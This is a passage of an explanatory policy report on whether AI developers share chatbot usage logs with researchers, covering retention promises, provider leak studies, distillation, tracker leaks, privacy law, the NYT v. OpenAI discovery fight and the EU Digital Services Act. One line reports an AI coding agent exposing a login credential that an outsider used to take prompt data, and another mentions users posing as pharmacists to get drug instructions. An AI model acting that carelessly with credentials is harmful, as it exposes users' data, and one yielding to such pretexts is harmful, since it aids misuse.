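Both large developers have since sought a way to monitor misuse without holding the text. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect patterns of misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers, so it was not yet clear how much misuse it would miss.

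Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement in early September. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, because Anthropic's help page still listed 30-day retention as the default in late November, including for the new Fable 5.2. Eligible customers can get zero retention on the Fable models for their own internal applications, but the option is temporary and Anthropic may withdraw it, so it falls short of the irrevocable guarantee Palantir wanted. The option is meant to lead to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that automates monitoring and lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

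These compromises may satisfy businesses, but they do little for outside researchers. If the logs move into customers' own storage, a researcher would have to ask each customer for permission. Anthropic also promised, in the launch text quoted on the forum, not to use the logs it keeps under the rule to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. Using those logs to study cyberattacks might be compatible with that promise, but using them to study how AI changes office work would probably break it.

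### Do providers keep what they say they delete?

Customers usually have to take a provider's word that it keeps nothing. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026), chief research officer at the security company Dragos, describes a way to test some of these promises. His team sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique "canary". Some canaries were web addresses that nobody had any other reason to visit, and others were fake login keys for empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore sent each canary in only one request to one provider, so if anyone opened the address or tried the key, he could tell which prompt it came from.

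The test ran from July to November 2026 and found signs of breaches at at least three hosting companies. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reported that in the worst case, attackers stole a couple of hundred keys and tried some within hours. Resellers on a marketplace for AI services could also read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, without hacking anything.

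UA.News reported that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems visited the planted addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention. The systems also visited addresses in some requests sent through hosting companies in the United States that resold the laboratory's models.

A visit to an address proves that a person or program read the prompt, but not that anyone stored it, because software might open links automatically as a request arrives. However, some visits came months after the only request that contained the address, which is hard to explain unless someone kept the text. A breach also does not prove that a provider broke its promise, since an attacker can copy prompts as they arrive. The results are a minimum, because a company could store every prompt for years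 without ever triggering a canary.

OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies ("providers") through one API, responded by removing three providers. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, in some cases as a precaution. Each endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter announced these steps in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) and said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

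ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identified them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. OpenRouter has not confirmed this, although it links to notices from all three. Their explanations, as ENTER.CO summarised them, differ a good deal:

- **Together AI:** an AI coding agent exposed a login credential, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
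- **Phala:** an attacker took control of a server that was processing requests.
- **Novita:** a routing mistake sent some requests for models from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, to MiniMax itself for more than five months.

Novita's customers could not have known who held their logs, and Novita's account of where the requests went would have been wrong for those five months. The published findings mostly concern hosts and resellers, and are not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic ignores its zero-retention contracts. Moore advises customers who cannot run their own models to deal directly with a major provider.

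A company that secretly kept logs after promising to keep none cannot offer them to a university without admitting that it broke the promise, so those logs are no help to research.

### Proposed remedies, and which exist

Pratt and Tanjaya propose that companies write data sharing into their contracts for the stated purpose of public accountability. Anthropic's 30-day rule is a partial precedent, because it changed the terms for deployers and cloud platforms at once. But the rule was for safety monitoring, and customers who resisted it would probably resist a clause for research even more. They might accept a narrower clause, under which a deployer could report only its industry and the purpose of its product, such as "accounting, payment reminders", without handing over any text.

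Deployers could report to a neutral body instead of to a developer that might compete with them. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest borrowing from the US Food and Drug Administration, which monitors medical products after they go on sale. If the body held raw logs, it would be an obvious target for thieves, so sending it only counts would be safer. The closest existing examples are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, but these collect reports of harm, not activity logs. Pratt and Tanjaya wanted governments to have plans for monitoring incidents by March 2026 and to extend the monitoring to the use of the riskiest models by March 2027.

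Shared log formats are further along, although engineers designed them for monitoring software. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for the details of an AI request, such as the model, the amount of text and the tools called. If deployers adopted these names, researchers could more easily combine technical records from different companies. The harder part of comparing companies is defining what counts as medical advice or a serious incident, and the standard names do not cover that.

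Hosting companies and intermediaries could also report on the open models they run or pass requests to, since the developers cannot. OpenRouter already publishes model rankings, sends out usage data in a newsletter, and keeps a public list of providers' security notices. Its figures cover only the requests that pass through its service, and it decides what to publish.

No host can report on a model that someone runs at home. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that developers of open models study digital "fingerprints", hidden marks that help trace a model or its output after release. PAI's survey found that none of the 12 providers had adopted watermarks or similar identifiers as of November 2024. A fingerprint might show that the accounting software runs on a particular open model, but not what the design firm's owner asked it to write.

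## What does a developer stand to lose by sharing?

A developer that has a log and every permission needed to share it may still refuse, because sharing could cost it money. Pratt and Tanjaya list "misaligned incentives" among the five main obstacles to sharing. Companies competing for users have reason to keep market-sensitive details private, and openness can also expose them to legal scrutiny.

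### What rivals could learn about the market

Logs record in detail what customers want. Suppose a developer's logs show that contract drafting has grown from 2% to 6% of use in six months, and that people drafting contracts ask for a new answer twice as often as other users. A rival that saw these logs would learn that demand is growing and that users are dissatisfied with the current product. It could then launch a legal product before the developer had fixed its own.

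Reporting only aggregates, and only for groups above a minimum size, protects the developer's secrets no better than a deployer's, because the totals for large markets are what a rival wants to know. But the developer could release figures six months late, or give each activity's share of use without the number of users. Anthropic already publishes breakdowns of how people use Claude, so it presumably finds some loss of this kind tolerable. Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to delay certain figures or make them less precise, but not to refuse a study of, say, how a chatbot responds to people in distress, from which a rival would learn very little about where to sell.

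### Training a rival model on the outputs

Raw logs contain thousands of a model's answers, which another company could use to train its own model. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

The best-known early example is Vicuna, a chatbot that researchers from several American universities released in March 2023. They trained Meta's LLaMA model further on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The training cost about $300. The team claimed that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, which suggested that anyone with a modest collection of logs could copy a leading product.

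The claim rested on a weak measure. The team put 80 questions to both chatbots, used GPT-4 to mark the answers out of 10, and compared the totals. GPT-4 tended to give long, fluent answers higher marks and was unreliable at checking mathematics and code. A ratio of marks also exaggerates how close two models are. If the marker gives 7 to any fluent answer and ChatGPT averages 9, a chatbot that is fluent but usually wrong would still be rated at 78% of ChatGPT's quality. The Vicuna team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The $300 also left out the far larger cost of training LLaMA, which Meta had paid.

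Two months later, Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested models trained this way. Human raters often thought the imitations were as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the imitations had copied its style and gained little of its factual knowledge.

Developers now describe copying on a much larger scale. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, and in February 2026 it warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was still trying to do so. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, targeting valuable skills such as coding and tool use. The accusations come from competitors, who also have an interest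 in tighter restrictions on Chinese companies, but the method is technically plausible.

If the accusations are true, they weaken the case against sharing logs with researchers. The companies Anthropic accused could open accounts and ask for the answers they wanted, so they did not need a leaked log. A university's sample of 50,000 conversations would be about 0.3% of what the companies allegedly collected, and most of it would be everyday requests of no special use for training a model.

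Logs contain some things a rival can't easily get by opening accounts, such as real users' requests and their reactions to the answers. An agent's log may also show how it worked through a long task. These are good reasons to keep raw logs on secure machines and to forbid researchers to train models on them, but they hardly apply to aggregate output, which gives a rival almost nothing to train on.

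### Embarrassment and lawsuits

The first company to share its logs risks looking worse than companies that keep theirs private. Suppose a researcher studies the shared logs and finds that one answer in 10,000 contains dangerous medical advice. If the chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, a newspaper can truthfully report 10,000 dangerous answers a day. A competitor whose chatbot gives dangerous advice twice as often, but which shares nothing, gets no such headline.

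A finding can also become evidence against the developer in court. A company that knew about a danger and did nothing is usually in a worse legal position than one that did not know. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked research in which Facebook's own staff had found that Instagram worsened body image for some teenage girls. In 2023 dozens of US states sued the company, by then called Meta, and cited its internal research. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is safer if it neither studies such questions nor invites outsiders to study them.

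This reason explains a developer's refusal to share better than it justifies it. Keeping the logs secret protects the developer, but the users who received the dangerous advice would be better off if somebody found out. The protection is also only partial, because a court may order the developer to disclose the logs anyway. The developer has a legitimate interest in accuracy, since a researcher could mistake people testing a chatbot for people in danger. A right to see the findings and comment before publication would address that concern without giving the developer a veto.

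### Lessons in misuse, and the cost of review

Some findings could help people do harm. If a report explains that users obtained instructions for making a drug by posing as pharmacists, other users will try the same story. Aggregation may not help, because even a one-line description of a group of conversations can reveal the method. This risk is a sound reason to withhold particular details, as Anthropic did in its 2026 pilot, or to delay releasing them until engineers have fixed the weakness. Most research on work, education or health would never raise this problem. Because the developer decides what counts as dangerous, it could hide merely embarrassing findings by calling them dangerous, unless an outside reviewer checks its decisions.

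Sharing also takes staff time to vet applicants, prepare the data, run the analysis and check the results for private details. The computing may cost less than this labor. If a model can process a million words for $1, processing 100,000 conversations of 1,000 words each would cost $100, which would pay for little of a privacy lawyer's time. A small developer could reasonably say that it cannot afford this work. A large one could limit the number of projects or charge funded researchers a fee, but cost alone would not justify turning everyone away.

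### Is privacy the real reason?

A more sympathetic reason developers can give for refusing is that the conversations are private. Research on advertising trackers has made some people doubt this reason. Trackers are code from other companies that websites, including chatbot websites, use to measure visits or target advertising.

In a September 2026 manuscript, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine AI services. Most of the team work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. They ran the tests in Spain in May, using all nine websites and the eight Android apps available (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). They typed questions about health, recorded the data that left the browser or phone, and repeated the test with different cookie choices, with guest, free and paid accounts, and with shared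 and unshared chats.

All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps also passed on material from the conversation. The table lists what the websites sent and one finding about an app.

| Service | Conversation data that reached outside services | Who could open an unshared chat's link |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Links | The user |
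| Claude | Links | The user |
| Gemini | Titles | Links not among the data sent |
| Grok | Links and titles; for shared chats, also the latest prompt and a screenshot | Anyone, unless the user changed the setting |
| Mistral's Le Chat | Links and titles | The user |
| Perplexity | Links; its Android app also sent the text that users typed | Anyone, if the chat came from a guest |
| Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI | None found on the websites | Links not among the data sent |

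A conversation's title can reveal a lot because the chatbot writes it as a summary. For example, a question about Parkinson's symptoms produced a title about early-stage Parkinson's symptoms. An identifier, such as a scrambled email address, often accompanied the data. In *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, Cornelißen (2026) pointed out that scrambling gives little protection, because an advertising company that already knows the address can scramble it in the same way and compare the results.

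Refusing cookies helped only partly. After the team rejected all non-essential cookies, 80.8% of the outside services stayed active, although an active service does not necessarily receive conversation data. On Claude, rejecting these cookies stopped the company from forwarding data to 11 advertising platforms. Paying for an account made no clear difference.

The study has limits. The team ran each combination of settings only once, after pilot runs gave consistent results, and one member classified the outside services by hand. The study excluded business plans. It also counted Google, Microsoft and Meta as outside companies even on their own chatbots, which makes the result for Gemini harder to interpret. Still, *Tracking Conversations* (2026) independently reached a similar result, finding outside companies' code on 17 of 20 chatbots. A few of the chatbots sent the full text of conversations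 to tools that record a user's session.

The companies have said little. When IMDEA Networks published its first results in May, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI, which makes Grok, had not replied to questions from El País (*Hay chats privados de IA en abierto por internet*, 2026). In the autumn, Google told a German news site that Google Analytics helps it monitor Gemini's performance and detect faults, and that it complies with European privacy rules, but it did not address the specific findings (*KI-Chatbots schicken Inhalte aus Gesprächen an Tracking-Firmen*). xAI, Mistral and Perplexity did not reply to the site.

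Some companies changed their practices or policies for unclear reasons. Perplexity stopped sending links to Meta in April, possibly because of a lawsuit in the United States. In August OpenAI added a note about outside trackers to its privacy policy. The researchers had told xAI about the public links in April, but on 10 September anyone could still open them.

Developers who let advertisers see chat titles may still be sincere when they refuse to share logs with researchers on grounds of privacy. Zahn, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, reported that the researchers who studied the leaks had no evidence that the recipients read the conversations. A link that only the user can open also reveals far less than a raw log. Some of the leaks may be accidental. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that trackers pick up the context of a chat through the same general-purpose code that reads the title and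 address of any web page. A marketing team could add such a tracker without thinking about what a chatbot puts in its page titles.

Grok's sharing is harder to explain as an accident, because somebody had to set it up to send links and titles to Meta and TikTok through its own server, where a user's ad blocker could not stop them. Developers can also prevent the exposure when they choose to, since *Tracking Conversations* found that chatbots' private modes sent no identities or conversation content to outside companies.

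The studies therefore show that several developers protect conversations less strictly than their users probably assume, but they can't explain why any developer refuses researchers, because nobody asked the developers for their reasons. A better test would be to offer a developer a study that protects users but leaves the commercial risk in place, such as one that releases only totals for large groups and lets the researchers publish whatever they find. If the developer still refused, privacy would probably not be the reason.

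### Reasons to share, and the case for rules

Developers can also gain from sharing. Pratt and Tanjaya argue that openness builds trust, which can bring investment and customers. They note that organisations are wary of adopting models whose reliability they cannot judge. A claim that a chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice is more believable when an independent researcher has checked it. Outsiders can also supply expertise the developer lacks. A specialist in eating disorders might recognise a harmful pattern in conversations that an engineer would read as ordinary talk about diets.

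Evidence of how common a harm is can also lead to better laws, and a developer with good figures might avoid a needlessly broad ban. Pratt and Tanjaya give the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent.

These incentives alone are probably too weak to persuade developers to share. Every developer benefits from a sensible law, including those that shared nothing, while the company that shared its logs bears the cost and the embarrassment. Companies with good results also get most of the reward for credibility, so the developers that outsiders most need to examine have the least reason to share.

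Pratt and Tanjaya therefore advise policymakers to identify where companies' incentives conflict with the public's interests, and to consider guidance or binding rules there. A rule that applied to every large developer would remove much of the disadvantage of sharing first, because each company's figures would appear beside its rivals'. It could also set out how to handle trade secrets and dangerous details, so that companies did not decide case by case.

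PAI is cautious about regulation. Pratt and Tanjaya acknowledge that it has drawbacks, and that governments may want to encourage innovation by protecting commercial secrets or sparing companies paperwork. They leave open which issues need binding rules. A badly written rule could also achieve little. If it required only "usage information", a developer could comply by publishing a few flattering percentages.

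## What does the law forbid, and what can it compel?

Almost no law requires a developer to share activity logs with researchers, while several laws restrict what it may share. The strictest general rules are in the GDPR, which protects people in the EU even if the developer is based elsewhere. Courts and regulators can force a developer to hand over logs, but usually for their own purposes.

### European data protection law

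Few raw logs are anonymous enough to fall outside the GDPR. A developer that removes identifying details from a log is handling personal data, so it must comply with the GDPR for that step even if the resulting log is anonymous.

Under the GDPR, a developer needs one of six justifications, called lawful bases, to give a log to a university. The most familiar is consent, but a developer could instead rely on "legitimate interests" if the study has a proper purpose, the data is necessary for it, and users' interests do not outweigh it. For a study of how well a chatbot answers questions about medicines, sharing a sample of 5,000 such conversations for researchers to read on a secure computer might pass this test, but sharing everything a million users typed would fail because the study does not need it.

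Under a separate rule, purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. The veterinary nurse who asked a chatbot about an antidepressant had no thought of joining a study, but the GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if researchers take safeguards, such as replacing names with codes and using no more data than they need. This exception doesn't solve a harder problem with the nurse's question.

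Her question concerns her health, and the GDPR puts health data in a special category along with data about religion, political opinions, sex life and a few other subjects. Companies may process such data only under specific exceptions, which do not include legitimate interests. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and research provided for by EU or national law. National laws differ, so a study that is lawful in one country could need extra approval in another.

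The EU's Court of Justice has read the special category broadly. In 2022 it held that the category can include data that reveals something sensitive only indirectly, such as the name of a person's spouse, which may reveal their sexual orientation. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. A large sample of chats will almost certainly contain a sensitive item, so a developer that wants to share raw logs without consent will probably need a law that permits it.

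Sending EU users' logs abroad requires further legal protection, and letting a researcher abroad view them on a screen counts as sending them. American companies can join a data-transfer framework that began in 2023, but most American universities cannot, because it is open only to organisations that certain US regulators supervise. Those universities would usually have to sign standard contract terms approved by the European Commission instead, and the parties would have to check that American law did not undermine those terms.

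The GDPR's penalties encourage developers to refuse requests for logs. A developer that shares logs unlawfully can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, while one that turns a researcher away breaks no rule in the GDPR.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them. It would protect the nurse's question if she asked her doctor, but normally not if she asked a chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. Many states have general privacy laws, but these mostly exempt data without identifying details if the recipient agrees not to re-identify anyone. A developer can therefore share redacted logs of American users with fewer legal obstacles, if its privacy policy allows it.

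The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may be a larger obstacle. It generally forbids companies that carry the public's messages from disclosing their contents unless a sender or recipient consents. Congress wrote the law with services such as email in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers conversations with a chatbot. If it does, a developer might need users' consent before giving raw logs to a researcher, though it could still share much of the metadata.

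In December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, sitting in California, refused OpenAI's request to keep a ChatGPT user's conversations sealed. The user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in a shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and the government of British Columbia and others are suing OpenAI over it. OpenAI based its request partly on the 1986 Act. According to Head Topics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case*, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT in this context. This is a narrow finding by one trial judge, and another court could decide differently after fuller argument.

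### Competition law and illegal images

A researcher who wants to compare chatbots needs data from several competing companies. Competition law limits what those companies may tell one another, because companies that know each other's prices, customers or plans may compete less. Pooled totals can also reveal such information. If only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

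In 2023, US antitrust authorities withdrew health care guidance that other industries had also used. It had treated an exchange of data as generally safe if an independent party managed it, the data was over three months old, and each statistic drew on at least five companies, none of which supplied more than 25%. A pooled statistic about chatbots might not have met these conditions, because ChatGPT alone probably accounts for more than a quarter of use. Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by sending data to an independent researcher instead of to each other, and by delaying publication. The risk is small when a study uses only one developer's logs.

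Raw chatbot logs can put researchers themselves at legal risk. Users upload pictures to chatbots and ask for new ones, so a large raw sample may include images of child sexual abuse. Knowingly possessing these is a crime in the United States, and the law has no exemption for research, so a researcher who finds such images cannot lawfully keep them as evidence for a paper. A narrow defence protects a person who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them.

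Developers can screen images against lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse material, but this misses new images, including AI-generated ones. The simplest precaution is to share only text, though that would not be enough everywhere, since Canada and some other countries also ban certain written material.

### The New York Times and 20 million ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit has produced what is probably the largest transfer of chat logs to outsiders. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on the newspaper's articles without permission. A federal court in New York later combined the case with similar ones. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. They also wanted to study how it drew on their reporting and how often it attributed invented claims to a newspaper, according to Bloomberg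 Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

The plaintiffs asked OpenAI for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and accepted its offer of 20 million. In October 2025, however, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and that handing over complete conversations would invade the privacy of people outside the case.

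Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that conversations without any news articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Fair use is a rule of US copyright law that permits some copying, and courts applying it consider whether the copying harms the market for the original. A broad sample of ChatGPT's answers could show whether people use it as a substitute for newspapers.

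Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found that three safeguards protected them: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted the use of the evidence. He also reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose telephones are tapped. That may not reassure users, who did not choose to share their conversations with a newspaper's lawyers.

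The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* dismissed both de-identification and the protective order as inadequate. It is right about de-identification but underrates the protective order, since a court can punish a lawyer who breaks it. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company also imposed access controls to prevent the newspapers from copying or printing irrelevant material. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) noted that the order to hand over chats did not affect customers of ChatGPT's business and education plans or of the API.

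OpenAI first delivered the logs in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in a sample of 20 million conversations, or roughly 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version the following month. Redaction on that scale would also make logs useless to a sociologist. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

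The parties still disagree about whether the sample is representative. In July 2026 the newspapers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to penalize OpenAI. They alleged that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and had replaced about 10% of the sample with other conversations. As a result, they said, the sample contained too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched news from the web. They also alleged that OpenAI had concealed a store of 78 million de-identified conversations and its ability to search them.

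*OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI denies breaking the court's preservation order or misrepresenting what it could search. The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions request. Deleted logs would also concern a researcher using any sample that a developer drew from its own logs, because deletions affect what the remaining logs seem to show.

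OpenAI has since used the logs in its own defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarised an October filing in which OpenAI said its expert had found 24 instances of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one per 830,000. The figure depends on the disputed sample, and a count of exact copies leaves out close paraphrases. The parties had asked the judge to decide issues without a trial and were still waiting on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

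### Why litigation is a poor route for research

A court can compel a developer to produce raw logs without its users' consent, which no university can do. But only the parties to a lawsuit can use this power, and only for questions that bear on their claims. Newspapers suing a developer, for example, could not use its logs to study loneliness, even if the logs contained the evidence. Protective orders also usually confine the material to the case, so most of what lawyers learn never reaches the public, whereas researchers need to publish their findings and let others check them.

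The parties are also opponents and have little reason to make each other's work easier. When the newspapers examined OpenAI's training data in 2024, they had to use laptops in one room in San Francisco. They reported almost a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replied that it had made a change the *Times* requested, that the *Times* had mistakenly stored its searches on a temporary drive, and that the newspaper only needed to run them again.

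Litigation can also expose an individual far more than a study would, because a researcher studying violent users would normally have to hide their identities. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Corley ordered the plaintiffs' complaints made public by 8 December, including the parts of the shooter's conversations they contain. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), she allowed deletions only for practical instructions on making weapons and for one person's name. She relied on the public's right to see court records and noted that much of the information was already in the press.

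### Access for vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, comes closest to giving researchers a right to logs. A psychologist at a Dutch university, for example, might want logs to study how ChatGPT answers teenagers who mention self-harm. Article 40 of the DSA applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated.

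1. She applies through an online portal. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose her funding. She must also explain why she needs the data, show that she can protect it, and promise to publish her results free of charge. Her study must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to minors or elections, or the company's measures against one.
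2. A national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator assesses the application. She may send it to the Dutch coordinator for an initial opinion, but the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For OpenAI that country is Ireland. The coordinator normally has 80 working days.
3. If the Irish coordinator approves, it sends OpenAI a formal request that specifies the data, the deadline and the method of access, such as a secure computing environment.
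4. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days.
5. The psychologist analyses the data and publishes. The coordinator can end her access if she no longer meets the conditions.

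User privacy is not on the list of objections because the regulator considers it when vetting the researcher. The formal request also creates a legal obligation, one of the GDPR's six lawful bases for processing personal data, so the company does not have to rely on its legitimate interests. The company does not choose the researcher either, which removes the bias towards people it already knows.

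However, the procedure is slow and suits only some subjects. For example, an economist studying whether chatbots save office workers time would struggle to describe the study as research on a systemic risk.

A simpler right gives researchers at universities and non-profit groups access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. But researchers would learn little about a chatbot this way, because almost all its conversations are private.

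The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

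So no Article 40 request can have forced OpenAI to share ChatGPT's logs yet, and there is no public sign that researchers have obtained another chatbot's private conversations this way. If the psychologist applied in early January, the Irish coordinator might not decide until the end of April. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the nearest existing example, in which AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research group, is using vetted access to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites.

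It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. They think ChatGPT's chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. A teenager can talk to ChatGPT about self-harm for hours without triggering a web search. If OpenAI persuaded the regulator that such conversations fall outside the law, the psychologist could study teenagers' searches but not the conversations that worry her most.

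### The EU AI Act and American disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information it needs to check whether they obey the Act. If that information is not enough, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

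The required documents describe how a developer designed, trained and tested a model, and do not include users' conversations. "Further information" is broader and could plausibly include usage data. For example, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents, and the Commission might ask for logs if it suspected a developer had hidden an incident. There is no public record of such a request.

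Independent researchers would gain little from the Commission's power to demand information. The Commission must keep confidential information secret, and the experts it appoints work for it. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to demand information, but an ordinary academic cannot require it to do so.

In the United States, no federal or state law appears to require developers to share activity logs with independent researchers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Neither law provides access to records of ordinary use.

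California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, goes a little further. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will publish the data. The figure could be useful but will be hard to interpret, because a company that reports 50,000 referrals may have many users in distress or may be good at noticing them. Finding out how many people in danger the chatbot failed to refer would require examining the conversations.

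Federal officials can also demand information. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet, to explain how they monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The answers go to the FTC, which decides what to publish.

### Proposals for new rules

Pratt and Tanjaya suggest legal safe harbours as one way to give academics and civil-society groups fair access. A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules will not face legal action. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for researchers who test AI models in good faith, to protect them from lawsuits and losing their accounts. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models make a similar commitment not to retaliate against qualified outside evaluators for testing their models or publishing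 the results.

These promises concern tests of a model. A safe harbour for sharing logs would also have to protect the developer. Suppose a developer removes identifiers, checks a university's security and obtains a regulator's approval, and then a hacker steals the logs from the university. A safe harbour would mean the developer isn't fined for the theft. Without that protection, its lawyers have good reason to advise against sharing. But protecting careless developers too would leave users worse off, so a developer that skipped any required step should lose the protection.

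A more cautious proposal is to let developers test new forms of access under a regulator's supervision. Pratt and Tanjaya want companies to explore how privacy-preserving techniques could apply to this kind of data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office already runs a "sandbox" in which organisations can try new uses of personal data with its advice. In such a sandbox, a developer could put 10,000 conversations in a data clean room and invite specialists to try to identify the users. If they succeeded, only a few vetted people would have had access to those conversations, whereas a full release could have exposed millions of conversations to many people. The developer would still have to obey the law during the trial, but it would know the regulator's view before expanding access.

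The most ambitious proposal is a national body that monitors how people use AI. Pratt and Tanjaya model it on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose Sentinel system lets insurers and hospitals keep their own patient data. The FDA sends them a question, such as how many people who took a certain drug later had a stroke. Each organisation runs the analysis on its own computers and generally returns only summary results. An AI monitoring body could similarly ask developers how often their chatbots recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. The body would need the power to check their answers, because a developer has more to lose from an embarrassing result than an insurer has from a drug's side effects.

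Pratt and Tanjaya's timetable for governments now looks optimistic. The EU and California had rules on reporting incidents by March 2026, which partly met the first target, but these rules cover only serious incidents at large developers. About three months before the March 2027 target, no government appears to have a scheme for monitoring the use of the riskiest models. ChatGPT's new duties under the DSA will have begun by then, but they will let researchers propose individual studies rather than monitor use continuously.

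### The case against compulsion

The strongest reason not to compel sharing is that a system built for research could be used for surveillance. Once a public body can read chat logs, police or immigration officials will want to use them too. Parliament could forbid that, but a later government could change the law. People who expect officials to read their chats, including those who most need answers, may stop asking about abortion, debt or depression.

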